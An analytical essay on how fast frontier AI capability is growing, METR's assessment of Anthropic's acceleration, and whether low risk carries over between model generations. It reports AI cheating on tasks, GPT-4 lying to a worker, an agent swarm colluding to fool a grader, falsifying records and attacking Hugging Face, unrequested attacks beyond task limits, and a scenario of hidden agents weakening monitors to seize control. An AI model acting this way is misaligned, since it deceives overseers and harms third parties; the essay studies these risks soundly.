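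On this scale, each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount. Linear growth on the index can therefore accompany exponential growth in time horizons. In a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best score rose at a roughly constant rate until mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then at a roughly constant rate about twice as fast.

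### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR can't measure a horizon well without tasks of about that length. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and called this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. One lucky success or unlucky failure on those five can move the estimate a lot. Adding long tasks is slow and expensive, because skilled people have to spend days on each one.

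Cheating is another problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Metavert reports that METR considers none of these figures robust.

Another test, which measures how well a model reasons without writing out its steps, is also becoming too easy for newer models. In the forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers estimate that Astra's time horizon on such tasks is between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in their test, but even its lower end is ahead of their forecast.

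### What a doubling time does to the deadline

Suppose the danger threshold is 16 times today's capability level. Because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, the threshold is four doublings away. If capability doubles every 4 months, developers reach it in 16 months, and if it doubles every 7 months, they reach it in 28. In general, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k, where k is the ratio of the threshold to today's level.

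If the threshold is really at 64 times today's level, the estimate was too low by a factor of four, but reaching the threshold takes only two more doublings, or 8 months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. If the threshold is at 4 times today's level, models reach it 8 or 14 months sooner than estimated. Even if models would have to become ten times more capable to be dangerous, that would take only about 13 months at the faster pace.

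An error in the doubling time matters more. Confusing a doubling time of 4 months with one of 7 shifts the estimated date by 12 months if the threshold is 16 times today's level, and by 18 months if it is 64 times. METR's January revision is a smaller example. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, equivalent to less than three months of progress, but shortening the doubling time from 165 days to 131 brings a threshold four doublings away about four and a half months closer.

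This is a reason to take pacing seriously even if we don't know where the threshold is. Stretching each doubling from 4 months to 7 would give developers as much extra time as they would have if the threshold were eight times higher than they thought.

Very large errors still matter. The highest and lowest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is 18 months of progress at the faster pace. The calculation also assumes that danger depends on something that grows like a time horizon. Sixteen times a 16-hour horizon is 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, and nobody knows whether a model that could do that much programming could also take over the world.

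The other assumption is that the doubling time stays the same. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave a reason to doubt it.

### What METR did at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. METR had much more access than outsiders normally get. According to Zvi, this included scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR also met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration.

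Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records of what those models could do.

For the main public estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, including scores for models that Anthropic had never released. Knowing when most employees could first use the unreleased models helped place them on the same timeline as the public ones.

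METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The company had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

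The interval understates how uncertain the estimate is. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

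Based on more than the index, most of METR's team thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their estimate might be too high if Anthropic's progress in 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if its models improve less at work that is hard to grade. It might be too low if more automation is already speeding up progress further.

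### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. If the total speedup is 1.9-fold, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

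The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, since a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a training run.

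Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to estimate how much coding agents help researchers from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree. Coding agents may well write longer code than people do, in which case his method would overstate their help.

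Anthropic redacted so much of METR's roughly 100-page report that readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the 80 percent figure much harder to assess than the 1.9.

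METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, including free use for its research. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told readers that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public statement understated the acceleration.

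### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Under the July 2026 version, the company crosses the threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

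In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which seemed to be happening by October.

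Cotra calls the November assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face. Zvi was less surprised, because people at the AI companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi wants Congress to obtain the full report. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that progress could by default speed up further, and has promised Anthropic's own analysis.

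### Whether the acceleration will compound

A company that moves twice as fast as before has halved its doubling time. If the doubling time then stays constant, growth is still exponential. The greater worry is that recursive self-improvement will keep shortening the doubling time.

For each doubling of capability to take less time than the last, AI has to speed up research by more than research gets harder. Suppose each doubling makes research 40 percent faster, but the next doubling takes 20 percent more work because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Each doubling then takes about 86 percent as long as the one before (1.2/1.4). If the first takes 4 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.9 and 2.5 months, and capability grows 16-fold in about 13 months, instead of the 16 months it would take if every doubling took 4.

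Now suppose each doubling takes 60 percent more work than the one before. Each then takes 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14, times as long as the last, and the four doublings take 20 months. AI speeds up research equally in both cases, but in this one progress slows down. So evidence that AI is making researchers much faster does not by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this in a July note for METR about a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

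Cotra estimates how much AI must already be helping. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these are equally important and experiments get no extra compute, researchers have to work 3², or nine, times as fast. Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty in the first step. She raises this to about 10 because researchers have been using up easy ideas faster, and compares the result to living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

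Her estimate depends heavily on her starting point, that overall progress is twice as fast as before. If it is only 1.4 times as fast, then by the same steps, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers would have to work about 3.2 times as fast. Her figure of 10 is close to the 12 that employees reported in the polls, but the polls are too weak to confirm it.

She thinks a simple extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, which makes the extrapolation harder to dismiss. But METR is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the details.

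### Reasons to expect slower growth

nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, apparently because the company had started to train them to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. It may have got the same benefit a year later, in which case its acceleration was mostly a matter of catching up. Each company sped up once, and nobody is moving at four times the original rate.

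This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and it might help explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other developers. METR would reply that AI has since become the main cause, but the evidence for that is mostly redacted. If Anthropic was catching up, its new rate should stay about the same, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas if AI is driving a feedback loop, the rate should rise again. Even if nostalgebraist is right, developers have only about half as long between one level of capability and the next as they did before the change.

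Model size could be another cause. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a new family larger than Opus, so some of the rise may be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the data well. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's fit also includes a lasting acceleration.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks use tidier tasks than people face at work, because a computer has to be able to grade the answers. Using internal OpenAI data, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If that continues, a model's test scores could double several times while its usefulness in research grows much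 less.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an AI can do unsupervised. It is weaker as evidence about Anthropic, because he uses little data from that company. METR has also seen signs that Anthropic's index sometimes understated how fast its models' real-world effects were growing. A model that is unreliable at real research can still be dangerous if an attack needs to succeed only once.

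Growth might also slow because its present causes run out. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing power. A company that uses 1 percent of its compute for this training can increase it tenfold by moving another 9 percent over. Once the share reaches 50 percent, the company can at most double it before having to buy more chips.

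### What an S-shaped curve would look like

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks almost exactly like an exponential at first and then levels off as it approaches a limit. Suppose capability starts at 1, has a ceiling of 20, and is initially growing at a rate that would double it every 4 months. After 4 months it reaches 1.97, whereas an exponential would reach 2. After 8 months it reaches 3.7 instead of 4. With measurements as rough as METR's, nobody could tell the two apart at either point. By 12 months the gap is clear, at 6.4 against 8.

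With this ceiling, capability reaches a danger threshold of 16 after nearly 24 months instead of 16 months. If the ceiling is 160, the delay is only about two weeks, and if it is 10, capability never reaches the threshold. The fact that exponential growth can't last forever is therefore little comfort unless it stops before the threshold. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the existing data doesn't show whether it will, since curves with very different ceilings can fit the early data almost equally well.

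### The months between generations

Suppose that before October 2025 Anthropic took six months to make a certain gain in capability, which we'll call one generation. The table shows how long the same gain takes under different readings of the evidence, and how long it takes to reach a danger threshold four generations away. The last two rows start from METR's main estimate and apply the two examples in which research gets easier or harder with each step.

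| Reading | Speed compared with before | Months per generation | Months for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| Lowest of METR's analyses | 1.1 | 5.5 | 22 |
| Other developers included | 1.4 | 4.3 | 17 |
| dprkay's growth rate after the jump | 1.63 | 3.7 | 15 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 3.2 | 13 |
| Highest of METR's analyses | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Main estimate, then compounding | 1.9, rising | 3.2, falling to 2.0 | 10 |
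| Main estimate, then harder research | 1.9, falling | 3.2, rising to 4.7 | 16 |

Choosing METR's highest analysis over its lowest changes the deadline by more than a year. Compounding changes it much less over four generations, because it saves little time at first. Compounding matters more if the threshold is further away, and it leaves developers with the least time just before they reach the threshold.

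Counting new models is a poor way to measure the interval. Anthropic's three unreleased models, for example, may not be three full steps. dprkay suspects two of them share their basic training with models the public can already use. Those two score only about 1.6 or 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's index, or roughly three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year.

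## Whether low risk in one generation carries over to the next

Extra months between generations help developers only if the models they have in the meantime are safe to study and use. AI companies and outside evaluators assess this for most major models, and they have nearly always concluded some version of "low risk". People often take that record as a sign that the next model will be safe too. Whether they are right depends on why the earlier models were low-risk.

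A model can be harmless because it is unable to cause a catastrophe or because it is unwilling to. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model would empty a bank's accounts. If the model can't break into the bank's computers, the money is safe whatever the model's goals are. But that lasts only until a later model can break in, and the company is working to make later models more capable. If the model could break in but reliably refuses, more skill doesn't by itself make it willing.

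Growing capability will therefore eventually end models' inability to cause harm, but it need not end their unwillingness. Unwillingness is harder to test than inability, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Developers also have to check it again for each model, since new training can change a model's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, who make the "one try" argument, think good behaviour in weak models reveals almost nothing about how strong ones will behave.

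Companies can also rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. More capable models are better at getting around these, so the safeguards have to improve as the models do.

### Verdicts from 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text, so nobody had to consider what it was willing to do. It was harmless because it was weak, so its low risk is poor evidence that models that can operate a computer will be safe.

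Some people expected the risk to stay low. The 2022 forum post *Why I’m Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk* dismissed existential risk for the next 10 to 20 years because companies would mostly turn general models into specialised tools rather than build sophisticated agents. One reply warned that larger models keep gaining abilities that nobody predicted. Another pointed out that the forecast required every research lab in the world to avoid building dangerous AI. The forecast period isn't over, but companies now sell agents and run thousands of them, so the post's main reason for optimism no longer holds.

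Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team that later became METR tested early versions of it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists this as the first of METR's evaluation reports. The testers checked whether the model could make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, all without help, and found that it couldn't. But in one exercise it lied to a hired worker, saying it had poor eyesight, to get help with a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. Despite this dishonesty, the testers could rule out a takeover because GPT-4 wasn't capable of one.

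Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, assumed that such reassurance would not last. It defined safety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models, and placed the models of the time at level 2. It required Anthropic to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. By November 2025 Anthropic's models were at level 3. Zvi reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping Opus 4.5 at that level had been a non-trivial decision. Anthropic expected to treat future models as level 4 for their ability to act on their own.

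### METR's six-month forecast

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 also considered later models. It concluded that GPT-5 and further incremental development of similar models were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, whether because the models made AI researchers more than ten times as fast or because they got hold of computers and ran on them beyond human control.

In November 2025 METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and extended the forecast by six months. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR combined the uncertainty in that figure and in how fast OpenAI's models were improving, and assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model for a while. It then took a value near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

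METR thought even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be too weak to cause either kind of catastrophe, partly because agents do worse in real life than in tests. For example, agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks had made severe errors when they tried to stock a vending machine.

METR based this verdict on what the model was unable to do, since it did not assess whether the model was aligned. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, such as that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

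In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast was about OpenAI's models, so this estimate didn't refute it. But anyone who had taken 13 hours 25 minutes as a ceiling for the whole industry would have been wrong within about four months.

METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents plausibly had the "ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This is compatible with the November forecast, because starting such a group is much easier than keeping it running while people try to shut it down. Still, METR could no longer reassure people that agents couldn't start one.

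In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward but expected that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work. METR now proposes to study companies' internal incidents, whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, and whether agents could do serious harm undetected. It also wants to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

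### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

In early 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Its reasons were that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals and wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for that. The claim about the model's goals therefore depended partly on its limited ability to deceive. As models become better at deception, the same kind of evidence becomes weaker, even if their goals stay the same.

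Anthropic also judged the risk from automated research to be very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's argument for this inadequate.

Several later assessments compared a new model with an existing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, argued that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July, also rates the risk as very low, "but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". The main reasons for the very low rating are that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than the company's best public model at the time and seems no worse aligned.

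That argument is reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but it can't carry over to the next frontier model, which by definition does something its predecessors could not. The label can also stay the same while the risk rises. If each of ten models were 20 percent riskier than the last, the risk would end up about six times as high as at the start (1.2¹⁰), though no single comparison would look alarming.

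Anthropic used to give each model a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them almost certainly couldn't speed up AI research much. By July it no longer relied on these tasks, because Opus 5 had beaten the best human thresholds on all but two. Instead, it pointed out that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress.

To assess biological weapons risk, Anthropic relied partly on a trial in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi objects that no smart user would watch a model idle for eight hours without stepping in. If he is right, a user could fix this problem with better instructions, without waiting for a new model.

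In September, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" risk, up from "very low". The labels have no probabilities attached, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. But a rating from July would have been too optimistic for a model released two months later.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability changed even faster. In February 2026, it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time (GPT-5.3-Codex system card). On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model (*Path to Astra*). Roughly, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

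The two announcements came about seven months apart. The February label was a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached the High level. If it hadn't, the move from High to Critical took less time than that.

OpenAI could once say that its models weren't skilled enough to be very dangerous hackers. For Astra, it instead relies on safeguards, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly describes one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the public form.

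Anthropic's own tests show that a new generation of AI can abruptly gain a dangerous ability that the previous one mostly lacked. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with the usual safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, succeeded in 131. The larger Mythos 5 had already succeeded in 221, so the jump did not surprise Anthropic, but it might have surprised a customer who knew only the Opus models.

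### The attack on Hugging Face

The swarm that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 had about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone on a hacking task. One concluded that it couldn't solve its task honestly and set up an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic grader would notice.

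For several days the agents worked together on ways to fool the grader and falsify the records of their actions. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the grader worked. Some deliberately ended their attempts so the others could learn from the result. In more than 7 percent of the records the investigators studied, agents had faked part of what they did, though these were trial fakes and easy to spot.

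Most of the activity came from OpenAI's unreleased research model, so a risk assessment published at release would have come too late. Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI, under an agreement that excluded the company's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. They looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in May and that the break-in to its own systems continued after that week. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader blames OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

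In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that before the investigation she thought a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for the answers to their tasks. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test to make it pass. Cotra evaluates models for a living and did not expect 1,200 agents to organise themselves, which suggests that how well one generation behaves is a weak guide to how the next will behave.

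The incident also shows that agents can be more or less willing to do harm. The agents were willing to attack another company, but they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. At least one refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether a particular round of training caused this behavior.

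Greater capability would have mattered most after the attack. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI eventually found and stopped them. Cotra imagines a more capable group that stays hidden inside an AI company, weakens the systems meant to detect it, and recruits the company's newer models. As the company hands over more of its work to those models, the group could gain control of the company's AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same models.

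She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden group by about the end of February 2027. They would also have to want to, which she thinks would take another jump in misaligned behaviour like the one she saw in July. Her remark that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover is only an impression. Even so, the damage in July stayed small mostly because of what the agents were aiming at and how little they tried to hide, and no earlier test had established that either would stay that way.

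### Whether newer models behave better

Low risk carries over to the next generation on some measures. In an automated audit, Anthropic found Opus 5 to be its most aligned model so far, ahead of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. It also cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company tested. When Anthropic's staff used it, it tried to bypass restrictions or access a service without authorization in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, about as often as Mythos 5. But it stated false facts more often than Opus 4.8 did.

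A rate of 0.01 percent would mean up to 100 such attempts per million responses. If the next model tries equally often but succeeds ten times as often, it will do ten times as much harm without being any more prone to misbehave. A company that wants to keep the harm constant therefore has to make its models better behaved as they become more capable.

A developer also has to be able to trust its measurements. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that some of Anthropic's reassurances went beyond its evidence, partly because models can recognise tests and the models that judge the results are very similar. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. Anthropic concedes that Opus 5 also often recognised that it was being tested, though less often than some other recent models. To reduce the problem, it uses real code and real working sessions in its audits.

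OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction on one test. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had run them in simulated networks with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that increase may come from greater skill, because these figures count only completed attacks and don't show how much more often Astra attempted them.

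Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. The company held the new model back because of its behavior rather than its capability, which is how a check on willingness should work. By November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, so the problem delayed the series by a couple of months at most. That short delay is consistent with both a real repair and a fix that only taught the model to pass the tests.

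These results don't form a trend. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their models more capable, but Anthropic's scores improved from one model to the next while OpenAI's got worse. This fits the idea that greater capability doesn't by itself reduce unwillingness. It also means developers can't assume a new model will behave as well as the last one.

### What a clean record can show

So far, no generation of AI has caused a catastrophe. Suppose there have been ten generations. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next one will be the first to do so. If *k* failures have occurred in *n* trials, the chance of failure in the next trial is

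(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no failures in ten trials, this gives a risk of 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. The risk could be higher without making the clean record very surprising. If each generation had a risk *p*, the chance of ten clean generations would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent, so 26 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. Getting the bound below 1 percent would take about 300 clean generations, or 75 years at four generations a year.

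These figures reflect the method more than AI. Laplace's rule assumes that every level of risk is equally likely, so before the first trial it gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, which nobody would have estimated for GPT-2. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1 percent, and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen about a hundred trials, would lower it to about 0.9 percent after ten generations without a catastrophe. The result also depends on what counts as a generation. Counting only the five main GPT models from GPT-2 to GPT-6 gives 1 in 7, while counting each of METR's 15 evaluation reports gives 1 in 17.

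Simply counting the generations without a catastrophe also gives each one equal weight, so GPT-2 counts as much as the models that attacked Hugging Face. The count can never include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

The biggest problem is that each generation is more capable than the last, so the safety of earlier generations doesn't show that the next will be safe. Similarly, if ten lorries cross a bridge safely, each heavier than the one before, their crossings show that the bridge can carry the tenth, but not that it can carry a heavier eleventh.

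Suppose the danger threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the first 20 generations. Each generation below the threshold rules out one possibility and leaves the rest equally likely. The table compares the chance that the next generation crosses the threshold with the risk given by Laplace's rule.

| Clean generations so far | Laplace's rule | Threshold somewhere in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
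| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 15 | 6% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 100% |

The same clean record makes the next generation look safer in one column and more dangerous in the other. The number 20 is made up. If the threshold could equally well lie at any of the first 1,000 generations, then after ten clean generations the chance that the next one crosses it would be only about 0.1 percent. Crossing the threshold also makes a catastrophe possible, not certain. People can't judge from the count alone which column is closer to the truth, so they need evidence about what the models can do and how they behave.

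An alternative is to ask what would have to be wrong for the next generation to be catastrophic. Someone might be 99.9 percent sure of each of four things: that the next model will be about as capable as existing trends suggest, that current models aren't hiding their abilities, that a takeover requires much more capability than the next model will have, and that they haven't overlooked some other danger. The chance that at least one of these is wrong would still be 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4 percent.

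On this argument, the next generation of AI is probably safe, but the remaining risk is still too high. A 0.4 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 32 million expected deaths, a risk no one would accept from a power station.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because being wrong about one of the four things need not lead to disaster. A surprisingly capable model might still be well behaved, or its developers might stop it in time. But 99.9 percent is a very high level of confidence, especially after a summer in which the attack on Hugging Face surprised one of its investigators. At 98 percent confidence for each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 8 percent, and if one mistake in ten led to catastrophe, the risk would be 0.8 percent. Ten generations without a catastrophe wouldn't show which estimate is right, because that would happen about 96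 percent of the time if the risk were 0.4 percent per generation and about 92 percent of the time if it were 0.8 percent.

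## Whether extra time turns into extra safety

Even a small risk in each generation adds up over several years. To add it up, economists use the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If H is the total hazard over a period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through safely. Getting through a year means getting through every week of it, and those chances multiply, which is where the exponential comes from. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

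Suppose a company takes 18 months to get from today's models to much stronger ones. The gains in capability carry a total step hazard of 0.6 however long they take, and having the models in the world adds a state hazard of 0.01 a month. Over 18 months the total hazard is 0.78, so the chance of a catastrophe is 54 percent. The table shows what happens if the company takes 36 months instead.

| Path | Step hazard | State hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
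|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 54% |
| 36 months, nothing learned | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 36 months, every hazard 19 percent lower | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 54% |
| 36 months, hazards halved from month 18 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 36 months, hazards halved from the start | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 38% |

If the company goes slowly without learning anything, it takes on more risk, because it spends twice as long with risky models. To be as safe as it would be on the fast path, it has to use the extra time to cut every hazard by about 19 percent. Timing also matters, because if the company halves its hazards only at the midpoint, it has already run half of its risks, and the slow path is barely safer than the fast one.

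### Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a model of an AI company. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations. The model runs from when AI can do all of the company's coding to when AI beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which takes 18 months at full speed.

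The company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. The total amount of computing power doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model as well as the current one. The hazard at any moment is

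hazard = (h + k × speed) × exp(−S)

h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast capability rises. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

In the model, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard when the research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power. Giving it all the computing power, 20 times as much, makes it only 2.7 times as fast, because of the assumed diminishing returns and because some learning needs no dedicated computing power. A month of research then removes about 21 percent of all later hazard.

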